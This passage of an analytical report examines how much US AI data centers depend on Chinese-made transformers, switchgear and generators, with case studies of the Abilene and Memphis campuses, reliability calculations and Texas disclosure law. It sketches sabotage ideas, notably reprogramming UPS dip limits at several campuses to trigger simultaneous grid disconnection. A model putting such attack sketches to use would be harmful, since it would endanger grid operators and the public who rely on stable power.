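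Chinese sales also dropped less than the fall in share from 27% to 10% suggests. Imports from China fell by roughly a sixth, from about $4.3 billion to $3.6 billion, while total imports under the heading more than doubled, from $16.1 billion to $35.4 billion. China's share fell mostly because other countries sold more.

### How large the 8,000 transformers could be

The 8,000 transformers in the count cannot all be like the one the government sent to Sandia, which cost nearly $3 million. At that price, 8,000 would have cost nearly $24 billion, more than six times the $3.6 billion of goods the United States imported from China under heading 8504 that year. Even if the whole $3.6 billion had been spent on the 8,000 transformers, they would have averaged $450,000 each. The true average must be lower because the total also includes power supplies and inverters.

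At $3 million each, $3.6 billion would buy 1,200 large power transformers, but the actual number is probably far smaller. In 2020, the last year covered by Mabee's complaint to federal regulators, official trade data showed 54 Chinese-made units above 100 MVA. Ben Boucher, a supply chain analyst at Wood Mackenzie, told Latitude Media that the United States had not relied much on China for large power transformers, but that imports from China had quadrupled since 2023. If 2023 resembled 2020, that would mean a little over 200 a year. This is a rough guess, since imports may have dropped after the 2020 order and Boucher did not say whether units or dollars had quadrupled. Still, the number is more likely in the hundreds than the thousands.

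The transformers China exports tend to be small. Their average price in 2025 was about $28,200, according to Chinese customs data reported in *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* (Pan, 2026). That is about a hundredth of the price of the Sandia unit.

Small units also explain how China can supply over half of one category and a small part of the total. Suppose the United States imports 100,000 small transformers at $100 each and 100 large ones at $3 million each. If 60% of the small ones and 5% of the large ones come from China, then China's share by units is

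(60,000 + 5) / 100,100 ≈ 60%

but its share by value is

($6 million + $15 million) / $310 million ≈ 7%

The commission's figure covers low-voltage transformers, so it provides little information about a campus substation, which uses a few expensive, high-voltage units.

China's share of imports is also larger than its share of purchases, because some of the equipment Americans buy is made domestically. The Climate Leadership Council puts imports at roughly 80% of the large power transformers Americans buy and 50% of the distribution transformers, which are smaller and closer to the customer. If China supplied 10% of the imported large transformers, it would supply about 8% of all those bought. BloombergNEF told St. John that imported transformers and switchgear come mostly from Brazil, Canada, Germany, Mexico and South Korea.

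Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment* estimates that the August 2026 order could affect more than $22 billion of imports since the start of 2025. That figure covers more than transformers, because the order also applies to batteries. By the Coalition's figures, the United States bought nearly $12 billion of Chinese lithium-ion batteries in 2025 alone, over three times what it spent on Chinese goods under the transformer heading.

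### The claim of rerouting through Vietnam and Thailand

The Coalition suspects that some Chinese transformers now reach the United States through Southeast Asia to avoid tariffs. Its main evidence is that Chinese exports to Vietnam and American imports from Vietnam under heading 8504 grew by similar amounts from 2020 to 2025. The exports rose by $1.5 billion, to $3.0 billion, and the imports rose by $1.4 billion, to $2.1 billion. The Coalition calls this a signature of potential transshipment, which here means shipping Chinese goods through a third country to hide their origin.

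Relabeling would produce such a match, but so would ordinary trade. A Vietnamese factory might buy Chinese inductors and build them into power supplies for American customers. Both products fall under heading 8504, so the Chinese part would be counted in the first total and then again in the second as part of the finished product. The two flows might also be unrelated, with Vietnam installing Chinese transformers on its own grid while its electronics factories sell chargers to Americans.

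The match is weaker still because the heading is so broad. The Coalition's figures for Chinese goods going to Vietnam and the United States total $6.6 billion, which would be nearly three-quarters of the $8.9 billion in transformers that China exported worldwide in 2025, by Pan's figures. Two countries are unlikely to have bought that much of the total, especially since Caixin Global's *China's Power Equipment Exports Jump 26%* (2026) links the growth in exports to emerging economies spending heavily on their grids. Much of the $6.6 billion was probably something other than transformers.

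Chinese exports to Thailand grew by $1.1 billion, while Thai exports to the United States grew by $2.5 billion. Even if all the additional Chinese goods had been re-exported to the United States at the same price, $1.4 billion of the growth in Thai exports would have come from other sources. The Coalition itself interprets this as a mixture of real Thai production and some Chinese goods passing through.

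Chinese companies have also built factories in these countries. Eaglerise, a Chinese transformer manufacturer, has plants in Thailand, Mexico and the United States, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Chinese Power Equipment Gains Global Traction* (2026). The company expects the Thai plant, at full capacity, to make about 700 transformers a month for renewable energy projects. A new plant like this would import Chinese parts and export finished transformers, so both totals would rise without any fraud.

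An investigator could get better evidence by checking whether Vietnam imports and exports units of the same six-digit tariff code, size and price within a few weeks of each other, and whether the supposed Vietnamese manufacturer has enough winding machines to make what it sells. US customs generally treats a product as coming from the last country where it was substantially transformed. Attaching a new nameplate doesn't count as substantial transformation, but winding the coils and assembling the core in Vietnam very likely would.

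China's share in the customs data leaves out relabeled transformers and those made in Chinese-owned plants outside China, such as Eaglerise's in Thailand. Relabeling misleads buyers about a transformer's origin, whereas they can find out that the Thai plant has a Chinese owner. The omission can be large. According to St. John, Chinese-owned factories in Southeast Asia and India produced about 40% of American inverter imports in 2025. Nobody has published a comparable figure for transformers.

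### Why data centers buy what utilities avoid

Boucher said in Wood Mackenzie's notice that utilities have largely avoided Chinese transformer suppliers since the 2020 order, and that most of the effect of the new order will fall on data centers, "who have been using Chinese units to minimize lead times". The shortage is worst for transformers above 100 MVA, the size range in which data centers have turned to Chinese manufacturers.

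The Coalition instead attributes the 8,000 imported units to "U.S. utilities", while Tom's Hardware repeats the count without naming a type of buyer. Boucher's reading deserves more weight because the count came from Boucher's firm, but it is one analyst's judgment, without a breakdown of sales. At least some utilities were evidently still interested in Chinese transformers. The Coalition reports that a group of utility executives visited a Chinese transformer factory in January 2026 and found that about half of the units on the floor were destined for the United States.

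The difference in delivery time is large enough to explain why data centers buy from Chinese suppliers. A Bank of America analyst quoted in Nikkei Asia's *Chinese suppliers set to gain from global AI boom despite trade tensions* puts the wait at under a year from Chinese suppliers and two to three years from American, European, Japanese or South Korean ones. In the second quarter of 2025, the average wait in the United States was 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid, according to EEPower's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows*.

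Tom's Hardware reports that AI data centers go from start to operation in under 18 months (78 weeks). A developer who orders a transformer on the first day and waits 128 weeks will have a finished building with no grid power for almost a year, while a Chinese unit would arrive in time. Price matters much less than delivery time, since electrical equipment makes up under 10% of the cost of a data center. A utility replacing an aging substation can order years ahead, so it has less reason to accept the political risk of buying Chinese equipment.

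Some widely quoted figures may overstate how much lead times have grown. Tom's Hardware, citing the research firm Sightline Climate, reports that lead times were 24 to 30 months before 2020 and have since risen to as long as five years. But 128 weeks is about 29 months, which is within the pre-2020 range. That range may describe only the largest units, and five years is the worst case, not the average.

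Chinese factories are faster partly because they have room for more orders. Nikkei Asia explains that making transformers takes skilled workers and winding machines that take years to obtain, so manufacturers elsewhere can't expand quickly. China already has a large industry facing a weak domestic market, and it no longer needs to import the special steel for the cores. Sieyuan Electric, one of China's larger equipment makers, opened an American subsidiary in 2024 because of the shortage there.

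Some of the Chinese equipment that data centers buy sits further inside the campus. Jinpan Technology says its North American business is mainly distribution equipment on the customer's side, and that the August order therefore doesn't affect it, according to China Daily's *Chinese firms unfazed by US grid equipment curbs* (2026). Jinpan has an interest in reading the order that way, but its description of its sales fits Boucher's account.

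If Boucher is right, Chinese-made transformers have been going to the customer's side of the meter, where few federal security rules apply and the campus owner decides how well to protect their tap-changer controllers and monitors.

### Switchgear

China is a less important supplier of switchgear. By the Coalition's figures, the United States bought $21.7 billion of foreign switchgear in 2025, up from $12.3 billion five years earlier, while China's share fell from 14% to 6%. Mexico supplied 40%, Canada 9% and Germany 6%.

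The Coalition also checked whether Chinese switchgear was being rerouted through Mexico. Over the whole period, Mexico shipped $41.5 billion of switchgear to the United States and bought only $0.46 billion from China, a ratio of 90 to 1. Chinese switchgear can't have passed through Mexico in large amounts, because Mexico didn't import enough of it. Mexican cabinets could still contain Chinese parts, which enter under other customs codes, and the ratio doesn't show who owns the Mexican factories.

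These figures are for heading 8537, which covers assembled panels and control cabinets. Individual breakers and switches fall under headings 8535 and 8536, so the total excludes a 345 kV circuit breaker imported on its own. That may be why Bloomberg, according to Tom's Hardware, found China's share still near 30% in certain transformer and switchgear categories. Without the names of those categories, it's unclear whether they include the breakers in a campus substation.

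### Turbines, engines and generators

Campuses that generate their own power buy mostly from American, European and Japanese manufacturers, which have little spare capacity. According to Patel's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026), GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are expanding their gas turbine production, and the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo has returned to the American market. Gas engines are scarce too. INNIO, a major producer, has nearly filled its delivery slots through 2028, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *AI数据中心爆发 潍柴动力PSI燃气发电订单加速放量* (2026), and deliveries from Caterpillar and Wärtsilä have generally slipped to 2028 or 2029.

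The largest known order for a Chinese supplier went to Jereh, a manufacturer of oilfield equipment. In July 2026 it announced that a subsidiary, J&F Power Systems LLC, had accepted a $1.465 billion order for gas turbine generator sets from an internationally known cloud provider that it didn't name. The newspaper article *约99.5亿元！杰瑞股份控股子公司拿下国际知名云厂商发电机组大单* (彭, 2026) presents the order as part of Jereh's expansion in North America but doesn't specify where the sets will go. Another Jereh subsidiary had earlier signed six contracts worth over $1.1 billion with five American customers. Jereh has clearly become a substantial supplier, though these sums may not cover all its orders, and not all the equipment is confirmed to be for American AI campuses.

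These generators are only partly Chinese. Jereh, a Chinese company, can assemble the sets in North America or make them at its factory in China. The turbines come from Siemens Energy, Baker Hughes and Kawasaki, according to 中财网's *杰瑞股份14.65亿美燃机大单落地 AIDC业务规模化爆发* (2026). A set that Jereh assembles in Texas around a German turbine would not appear in the statistics as a Chinese generator.

It is not public who will have remote access to the sets. The company that packages a turbine with a generator often supplies the control panel as well. According to an analyst's note summarized by 中财网, Jereh is also moving into storage, microgrid control and lifetime equipment service. A maintenance contract with remote monitoring would give Jereh the kind of access that Deye used in 2024. By 中财网's figures, Jereh has delivered over 220 sets totaling more than 1,400 MW, or about 6.4 MW each. A 400 MW campus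 would need more than 60 sets of that size and could easily tolerate the failure of one, but not a fault in software that all of them share.

Weichai, a Chinese engine manufacturer, reaches the same market through Western companies. 中财网 describes Power Solutions International, an American manufacturer of gas engines, as part of the Weichai group and reports that power generation products brought in 81% of its revenue in 2025. The site doesn't give the size of Weichai's stake, which would help determine whether the American company is a Covered Foreign Entity under the August order. Either way, the engines it makes in the United States would not be foreign-produced.

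Weichai's French subsidiary, Baudouin, supplies the American company Generac with engines for backup generators of 2.25 to 3.25 MW, according to 中财网's *潍柴动力深度绑定亚马逊AIDC备电链 硅谷订单引爆柴油发电新周期* (2026). Generac has a $2.4 billion agreement to supply Amazon, with the first deliveries due in 2027 and 2028. Amazon may therefore receive American-branded generators with engines from a Chinese-owned French company, although the site doesn't confirm that Baudouin's engines will go into that order or specify where Baudouin builds them.

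Weichai sold 1,400 data center engines worldwide in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026. China will probably export over 6,000 high-power diesel generators in 2026, according to an industry official's estimate in Yicai Global's *China’s High-Power Diesel Generator Exports to Top 6,000 in 2026* (2026). That figure covers all destinations, and no published count gives the American share. Yuchai's data center engines are booked through October 2027, according to Yicai Global's *AI Data Center Boom Saved Diesel Generator Market, Yuchai Exec Says* (2026).

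### Loss of supply without an attack

RAND's 2026 assessment treats loss of supply as a problem in its own right. It examines which electrical equipment AI data centers need, where the supply chains are vulnerable, and how those vulnerabilities affect the American grid's ability to meet AI demand by 2030. RAND finds that procurement problems can hold back grid-connected, behind-the-meter and off-grid projects alike, so a developer can't escape the shortage just by leaving the grid.

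The shortage is already slowing construction. According to the Coalition, analysts in April 2026 expected almost half of the data centers planned for that year to be late or canceled, partly for lack of transformers, switchgear and batteries. Only about a third of the 12 GW planned was under construction. Other obstacles contributed, so a better supply of equipment would not have kept all of these projects on track.

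Wood Mackenzie estimates the 2026 shortage of power transformers at 15%. Suppose that American buyers want 100 large transformers, manufacturers can deliver 85, and 10 of those come from China. The 10 is an assumption, since the real number isn't public. Losing the Chinese units would raise the shortage to 25%, whether Beijing stopped the exports or Washington banned the purchases. Utilities that already buy elsewhere would mainly face higher prices and longer waits, while data centers that counted on the Chinese units would have to find another supplier and wait behind its existing customers.

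Buying from South Korea or Mexico reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because factories there may need Chinese materials. The Climate Leadership Council calls this indirect exposure and cites magnets as a precedent. In October 2025 China announced controls, now paused, on certain foreign-made products that contain rare earths processed in China. A similar rule for the electrical steel in transformer cores could delay transformers even if no Chinese company had built, sold or serviced them.

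New American factories won't solve the problem soon. Culler and colleagues note that the United States lacks the capacity to make extra-high-voltage transformers, which are used on lines of 345 kV and above. Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues write in *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* (2025) that permits, regulation and supply chains limit what anyone can build before 2030, and they consider existing assets the most practical way to keep or add generating capacity in the near term. A data center that takes over an old power plant's grid connection may need fewer new transformers, but its owner also inherits any controllers, relays and remote connections the previous owner left.

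## The substation and on-site power plant of the Abilene campus

The clearest Chinese connection in the public records of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is a group of 28 emergency generators from Baudouin, the French subsidiary of the Chinese engine manufacturer Weichai. The campus depends far more on its large transformers, but the records don't name their makers.

Crusoe, an American data center developer, built the campus's eight buildings. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Bloomberg (2026) reported that the campus will draw 1.2 GW at full load. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that all eight buildings were operating by November 1, 2026, with 824 MW going to the computers. Cooling and electrical losses presumably take most of the rest. Fortune (2026) reported that Crusoe is also building two data centers and a power plant next door for Microsoft. Epoch AI's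 *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that the first of those buildings will open in September 2027.

### The two substations

The contractor Mortenson built both of the campus's substations for Lancium, the company developing the site. Mortenson's *Abilene Data Center Development* describes a 200 MW substation at 138 kV, begun in 2022, and a 1 GW substation at 345 kV, begun in 2025. Mortenson enlarged the 138 kV substation in 2024, partly by moving a large transformer there from a nearby substation.

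The 345 kV substation has five main transformers. Because of procurement problems, Mortenson installed three temporary units, which allowed it to energize the whole substation by March 10, 2026. It expected to finish replacing them with permanent ones by October. The design includes an in-service spare, a transformer that is already connected and can take over another's load. Mortenson doesn't make clear whether the spare is one of the five.

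Some of the temporary transformers may have come from closed power plants. The Coalition for a Prosperous America and Transformer Technology both report that Crusoe refurbished such transformers as a stopgap. Transformer Technology credits Bloomberg, so both accounts probably come from the same article. Neither confirms that these were the units Mortenson installed.

A transformer from a closed power plant is unlikely to be Chinese-made. The United States imported very few large Chinese transformers before 2009, and a plant old enough to close probably bought its transformers before then. But whoever refurbished the transformer may have added new monitors or a new tap-changer controller, which could have been made anywhere.

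The permanent transformers are more likely to be imports. Crusoe told Bloomberg that it kept to its schedule by ordering electrical equipment early, in some cases before export barriers went up. It did not name the countries or the manufacturers. Crusoe was in a hurry and Chinese factories deliver faster than most, so it had a reason to buy from them, but that doesn't show that it did.

Crusoe may have made some of the switchgear itself. The Oklahoma Department of Commerce's *AI infrastructure company Crusoe to open manufacturing facility in Tulsa* describes a planned $10 million factory for data center equipment, including switchgear, but does not link the factory to Abilene.

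### Turbines and emergency generators

The public knows more about the equipment that burns fuel, because Texas regulates its emissions. A draft *Federal Operating Permit* from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) lists ten gas turbines and 62 emergency generators. The site appears in it as Longhorn Data Center, so a search for OpenAI could easily miss it. *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* (Meszaros, 2025) connects that name to Crusoe, whose employees handle the permit for the association that holds it.

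Five of the turbines are LM2500 models from GE Vernova, rated at 34.1 MW each. The other five are Titan 350 models from Solar Turbines, a subsidiary of Caterpillar. Both manufacturers are American. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* puts the plant's total capacity at 360 MW and dates its completion to January 2026, based on satellite images.

Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) states that the plant will ultimately serve as backup for the data halls, in place of diesel generators. If each of the eight buildings needs 150 MW, an eighth of 1.2 GW, the plant's 360 MW would keep two of them running. Because the plant uses two turbine models, the Titans could still supply about half of its output if a fault in the GE control software stopped all five GE turbines.

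The campus association has applied to burn diesel in the GE turbines for up to 200 hours a year each, according to TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*. That would help if the gas supply failed, but the draft operating permit lists the main diesel tank's capacity as 40,000 barrels in one place and less than 75 cubic meters, or about 470 barrels, in another. At typical efficiency, 40,000 barrels would run the five turbines for nearly six days, and 470 barrels would run them for less than two hours.

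Crusoe may add far more generation. It has ordered 29 GE turbines totaling nearly 1 GW, and Cleanview suggests that most or all could be for Abilene because, together with the Titans, they would provide 1.2 GW. That is weak evidence, because the two substations can already supply 1.2 GW and Crusoe has other projects. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, which covers a separate application, describes additional generation at the site, some of which may be for Microsoft, but doesn't name the equipment or its buyer.

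The permit authorizes 62 emergency generators with a combined capacity of about 170 MW, but it doesn't prove that they were installed. Caterpillar made 34 of them, totaling 91.5 MW. The other 28 are 2.8 MW units from Baudouin, totaling 78.4 MW, or 46% of the capacity. Crusoe's original application, which TCEQ (2025) sent to local legislators that January, listed only 18 emergency generators, all from Caterpillar. Crusoe therefore added the Baudouin units later, perhaps because Caterpillar's delivery times were too long.

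Baudouin may have supplied only the engines, as it does for Generac. The permit doesn't identify who assembled the units or who made their controllers, which determine whether someone could stop a generator remotely.

Disabling these generators would do little harm while the campus had grid power. In a blackout, their failure could stop cooling pumps or other essential equipment, depending on what Crusoe has connected to them. They total 170 MW, so they can't be meant to carry the computing load.

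### What the records leave out

| Equipment at Abilene | Quantity | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers, 138 kV substation | Unknown | Unknown |
| Main transformers, 345 kV substation | Five | Unknown |
| High-voltage breakers and protective relays | Unknown | Unknown |
| Smaller transformers and switchgear | Unknown | Unknown |
| UPS units | Unknown | Unknown |
| Battery storage | None mentioned | Unknown, if any |
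| Gas turbines | Five | GE Vernova (American) |
| Gas turbines | Five | Solar Turbines (American) |
| Emergency generators | 34 | Caterpillar (American) |
| Emergency generators | 28 | Baudouin (French, Chinese-owned) |

None of these records lists where any of the equipment was assembled, so it is impossible to tell whether any of it is Chinese-made. They also don't show who has remote access to it. A turbine's maker often monitors it remotely under a service contract. A campus owner can refuse that access or limit it to readings, but Crusoe hasn't published its arrangements.

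The gaps result from what governments require companies to disclose. Transformers, relays, UPS units and batteries don't normally emit regulated pollutants, so an air permit doesn't need to list them. Anyone can therefore look up the brand of each emergency generator, which may run for only a few hours a year, but not the brand of the relays that could disconnect the whole campus.

Most of the companies that Bloomberg asked about the origin of their equipment, including Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, declined to comment. They may have good reasons, since a list of relay models would help an attacker. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from verifying claims that Abilene is full of Chinese equipment or that it has none.

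### xAI's Memphis site

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, has an even larger site in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI ranks its Colossus 2 as the largest known AI data center, with 1,246 MW going to the computers. The company's first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, is a separate building.

In July 2025 the county health department permitted 15 gas turbines at Colossus 1, with a total capacity of 247 MW. These turbines are also American and come from Solar Turbines, like half of those at Abilene. The main power plant for Colossus 2 is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

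The main difference is that xAI's Memphis site uses Tesla Megapacks, so the maker of its battery control software is publicly known, whereas Abilene's records don't mention a battery. Tesla assembles Megapacks in Lathrop, California, among other places, and hasn't disclosed whether the cells in the Memphis units are Chinese or South Korean.

As at Abilene, little is known about who made the large transformers, relays and UPS units at Memphis. So the two largest American AI companies to build with on-site power have disclosed the least about the equipment that connects them to the grid.

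### Transformers for a 1 GW campus

A made-up campus can show how much depends on a few transformers. Suppose that it draws 1 GW at a power factor of 0.95. The power factor is the share of the electrical capacity in use that does useful work, and transformers need enough capacity for the rest as well:

1,000 MW / 0.95 ≈ 1,053 MVA

Four transformers of 300 MVA can supply 1,200 MVA, which is enough with some margin. The owner buys a fifth as a spare and connects all five. Further in, about 350 transformers of 3 MVA lower the voltage for the server halls. Losing one of those affects 0.3% of the load, so the large transformers matter most:

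| Large transformers lost | Remaining capacity | Power available |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,200 MVA | 1,140 MW |
| Two | 900 MVA | 855 MW |
| Three | 600 MVA | 570 MW |

The campus can lose one transformer without reducing its computing. If it loses two, it has to shed 145 MW of load, and if it loses three, 430 MW. Engineers can sometimes run a transformer above its rating for a few hours, though this ages it faster, so the campus might briefly be able to shed less. A 360 MW gas plant connected on the campus side of the transformers would more than cover the loss of two. If three were lost, it would raise the supply from 570 to 930 MW.

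How much the spare helps depends on why transformers fail. Suppose that each one breaks down at random about once in 100 years and takes two years to replace. It will be out of service about 2% of the time. With only four transformers, the campus would be short of capacity whenever any of them was out:

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8% of the time

With five, it is short only when at least two are out at once:

1 − 0.98⁵ − 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.4% of the time

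The spare reduces the risk by a factor of about 20. A second spare would reduce it to less than 0.02%.

This calculation assumes that the transformers fail independently. A flaw shared by all five, such as a batch of bad bushings or a tap-changer controller that accepts forged commands, could make them fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If there were a 1-in-200 chance each year that someone used such a flaw to wreck all five, and replacements took two years, the campus would be short of power for about an additional 1% of the time. The second spare would not reduce this, because it would have the same flaw.

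The probabilities are invented, but with any similar figures, a shared flaw can easily become the larger risk once an owner has one spare. This is also a reason to check what the transformers have in common besides their country of origin. The same bad command can make five South Korean transformers with identical controllers fail, but it cannot affect five Chinese transformers that have no controllers.

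A spare that is already in service can take over quickly because it is on the same control network as the other units. This connection is another weakness, since an intruder who reaches those units can probably reach the spare too. A spare in storage cannot receive commands until someone connects it.

Abilene may have been less vulnerable to shared transformer flaws during its rushed construction than it will be later. If the temporary transformers came from different closed plants, they probably differed in age and make. Three identical new replacements would be more reliable in most ways, but they would all have the same weaknesses.

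The smaller transformers are less of a problem because most have no electronics. The UPS units beside them do contain electronics, and an operator who buys hundreds of one model gets the same firmware in each. An attacker with access to the UPS management system might therefore cut power to more computers than one who attacked a large transformer.

### What an outage does to training

A short outage delays a training run very little. If the developer saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and needs three hours to restart after the power returns, an outage destroys 15 minutes of work on average. The total loss is then 3.25 hours plus the outage itself, and 3.25 hours is 0.15% of a 90-day run.

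Developers already deal with interruptions to training. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a training run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, mostly from hardware faults. Epoch AI's estimate of 50,000 chips in Abilene's first building implies about 400,000 in all eight. If those chips were equally reliable and all worked on one job, the job would be interrupted about every eight minutes. Developers of such large systems therefore have to save their work often and replace failed parts quickly.

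Unlike these everyday faults, a power failure affects every chip at once. The chips cool suddenly, which strains their solder joints, or briefly overheat if the coolant pumps stop before the chips do. Parts that were already weak tend to fail when the power comes back. If 0.1% of 400,000 chips failed, staff would have to replace 400. They would also have to restore the load in stages, because neither the grid nor a gas plant can safely take on hundreds of megawatts of load instantly.

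Repeated outages are much worse. If a saboteur could trip the main breaker once a day, the campus would lose at least 3.25 hours of computing a day, or 13.5%. That is nearly as much as it would lose if two large transformers broke down. Staff would probably find the cause within days and disconnect the equipment the saboteur was using, but repairing a wrecked transformer would take longer.

A new transformer can take up to four years to arrive, according to a Wood Mackenzie estimate in E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*. In the example, a campus that lost three transformers and had no gas plant would have 57% of its power. A 90-day training run could continue on fewer chips but would take about 158 days. That delay might hurt a developer racing a competitor more than the cost of the equipment would.

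Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion. Spread over five years, that is about $6.2 billion a year, so leaving 43% of the campus idle for a year would also waste roughly $2.7 billion. This estimate is somewhat too high, since the buildings will last longer than the chips. Even at $10 million, a spare transformer would cost less than 0.4% of the $2.7 billion. Price is not the main obstacle to keeping a spare, but a spare also takes up a factory slot that another campus may need.

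### The loss of 1,500 MW in Virginia

A campus can also disturb the grid that supplies it. On July 10, 2024, a surge arrester failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Automatic equipment at both ends of the line kept reconnecting it while the fault remained, and the voltage in the area dipped six times in 82 seconds, according to a NERC review.

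Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, and a UPS can easily carry computers through one dip. But owners had set many of the UPS systems to count dips and switch to backup power if there were three within a minute. The systems did so, and about 1,500 MW of data center load left the grid with no instruction from the utility. Staff had to reconnect many of the sites by hand.

The loss of demand pushed the frequency from 60 to about 60.05 hertz, and the voltage rose so high that operators had to disconnect equipment that normally supports it. Nobody lost power. 1,500 MW is a small part of the eastern American grid's supply.

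Texas has a separate and much smaller grid. ERCOT, its operator, has calculated that the grid can lose about 2,600 MW of demand at once before the frequency rises to an unsafe level. Abilene's 1,200 MW is nearly half of that, and the Microsoft site next door will add several hundred megawatts. If both sites responded to a single fault the way the Virginia data centers did, the grid could lose most of the 2,600 MW at once.

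The Virginia event was an accident and did not involve Chinese equipment, but it suggests a way to attack the grid from the customer's side of the meter. Someone with access to the UPS settings at several campuses could lower the limit from three dips to one. The change would have no visible effect until the next lightning strike, when all the campuses would disconnect at once. Investigators might at first take it for another accident.

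Such an attack would require only access to the software that manages the UPS units, whether or not they were Chinese-made. But a manufacturer with remote access to many sites would have an advantage, because it could change the units at all of them at once.

### The Texas reporting law

Texas has its own law on Chinese grid equipment, the Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act of 2021. It bars businesses from agreements that give certain foreign companies direct or remote access to critical infrastructure, including the electric grid. The act covers companies headquartered in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or controlled by owners from those countries.

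Under a 2023 law, Senate Bill 2013, companies that register with ERCOT to take part in the Texas electricity market must also report purchases of critical grid equipment or services from such a company. For each purchase, they must attest that the seller will not gain access to or control of the equipment.

The reporting requirement depends on who owns the manufacturer, not where the factory is. A registered company would have to report a critical transformer from a Chinese-owned plant in Mexico, but not one that a German company made in China. The rule addresses the risk of sabotage better than the risk of supply disruption, since an embargo could also stop the German company's exports from China.

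The main weakness is an exception for access that the buyer allows "for product warranty and support purposes", which is the usual reason a manufacturer has remote access. So a battery maker could keep a support connection that also lets it change settings, and the buyer could still truthfully sign the attestation.

The law applies to a campus only if the campus is registered with ERCOT. American Electric Power, the utility group that owns the transmission lines at Abilene, takes part in the ERCOT market and has to report its own purchases. A data center that buys electricity through a retailer doesn't have to register, so its transformers, UPS units and batteries could all come from Chinese companies without anyone reporting them to ERCOT.

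A campus with its own power plant may be in a different position, because generators that run in parallel with the Texas grid generally have to register, even if they mostly serve one customer. So do large loads that ERCOT pays to reduce their consumption on command. The draft permit states that Abilene's turbines don't sell electricity to a utility, but that statement was made to determine which air pollution rule applies and doesn't settle whether the turbines' owner has to register.

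Even for a registered campus, the Texas law would probably cover only equipment that is critical to the grid. Weichai's ownership may make Baudouin a covered company, but the law would probably still exclude the Baudouin generators, because emergency generators that run only when the grid has failed are hardly critical to it. The 2026 federal order could cover some equipment that the Texas law doesn't, though whether it applies to campuses is uncertain.

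### How seriously to take the exposure

In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI risks, warned that many critical data center components come mainly from China. It described an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. It also expected China to delay shipments of transformers and generators if the AI race became close.

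Gladstone understandably withheld the details of the attack, so outsiders cannot check the cost or the length of the outage. The attack may not involve Chinese equipment at all. Replacements would take just as long to arrive after a shooting like the one at Metcalf as after a hack. The warning about delayed shipments is easier to assess. Even without Chinese interference, Abilene needed three temporary transformers, so deliberate delays could clearly do serious harm to a campus that had ordered from China.

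*AI Geoeconomics* (Collins and Bronk, 2025), a working paper from Rice University's Baker Institute, argues that governments should treat data centers and the grids that feed them as a single security problem. It warns that someone who can alter the firmware of power equipment could take billions of dollars' worth of computing offline, and it advises buyers to assume that Chinese technology hardware contains backdoors.

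The paper's best evidence concerns Southeast Asia, where it counts 147 power plants, with about 34 GW of capacity, that Chinese companies own fully or in part. The owner of a plant can cut its output without a hidden device. Exposure is uneven even within the region, with nearly half of the capacity in Indonesia and none in Johor, the fastest-growing data center area in Malaysia. The paper identifies no Chinese-owned plants in Thailand, although in some months the country imports almost a quarter of its electricity from Laos, where Chinese companies have a large role in the power system.

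That evidence has little bearing on Abilene, where an American utility group owns the transmission lines and American companies made the turbines. The paper's evidence about equipment alone is weaker. It treats the discovery of undocumented radios in inverters and batteries as established, although the original report relied on two unnamed sources. It also cites Bloomberg's stories about tampered server motherboards, which the companies involved denied.

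Collins and Bronk acknowledge that some specialists in industrial control systems worry less about built-in flaws than about ordinary remote attacks, but argue that a built-in backdoor would be worse. It would be easy to deny, they say, and the only remedy may be to replace the hardware, which few owners could afford. The point about replacement may hold for a national telephone network, or for a battery whose controls are hard to separate from the rest, but it applies less to a transformer, because the owner can replace a suspect controller and keep the tank, core and windings.

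Krejsa argues that new equipment could make the grid safer. Chinese hackers have already entered the American grid, where operators have added digital tools to equipment not designed for a network. Newer batteries and inverters run on software, so their makers can build in modern security and fix flaws as they emerge. A grid with many such devices can also isolate a disturbance before it spreads. Krejsa suggests that the United States might accept Chinese dominance in "dumb" components while keeping control of more important ones, such as battery storage.

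Being able to update equipment is an advantage only if the owner can trust whoever sends the updates. Krejsa also warns that the United States depends on China for many of these technologies. Krejsa's argument still weakens the case for judging a campus by the country its hardware comes from.

Krejsa also notes that the large AI companies understand both energy markets and Chinese hacking, and recommends that they use their purchasing power to demand better security from equipment makers. A company spending $31 billion on a campus is in a strong position to do this. Before signing a contract, it could require every supplier to list the remote connections in its equipment, although a developer that needs a transformer within months may not want to risk losing its place in the supplier's queue.

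## Inspecting, isolating and replacing suspect equipment

A campus owner who distrusts a piece of power equipment can inspect it, cut it off from outsiders or replace it. A new large transformer may take years to arrive, so an owner who chooses replacement will still need to inspect and isolate the old equipment until then.

### What inspection can find

Before a large transformer leaves the factory, engineers measure its turns ratio and losses, run it hot for hours and apply voltage surges that simulate lightning. After delivery, the owner's engineers repeat the simpler measurements to look for transport damage and check that the tap changer responds to commands from the control room. These tests find bad insulation and loose windings but rarely a hidden function, because engineers only try the functions in the specification. The buyer's representative at the factory can also photograph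 the open cabinets and record serial numbers, which makes it easier to notice if anyone swaps a part in transit.

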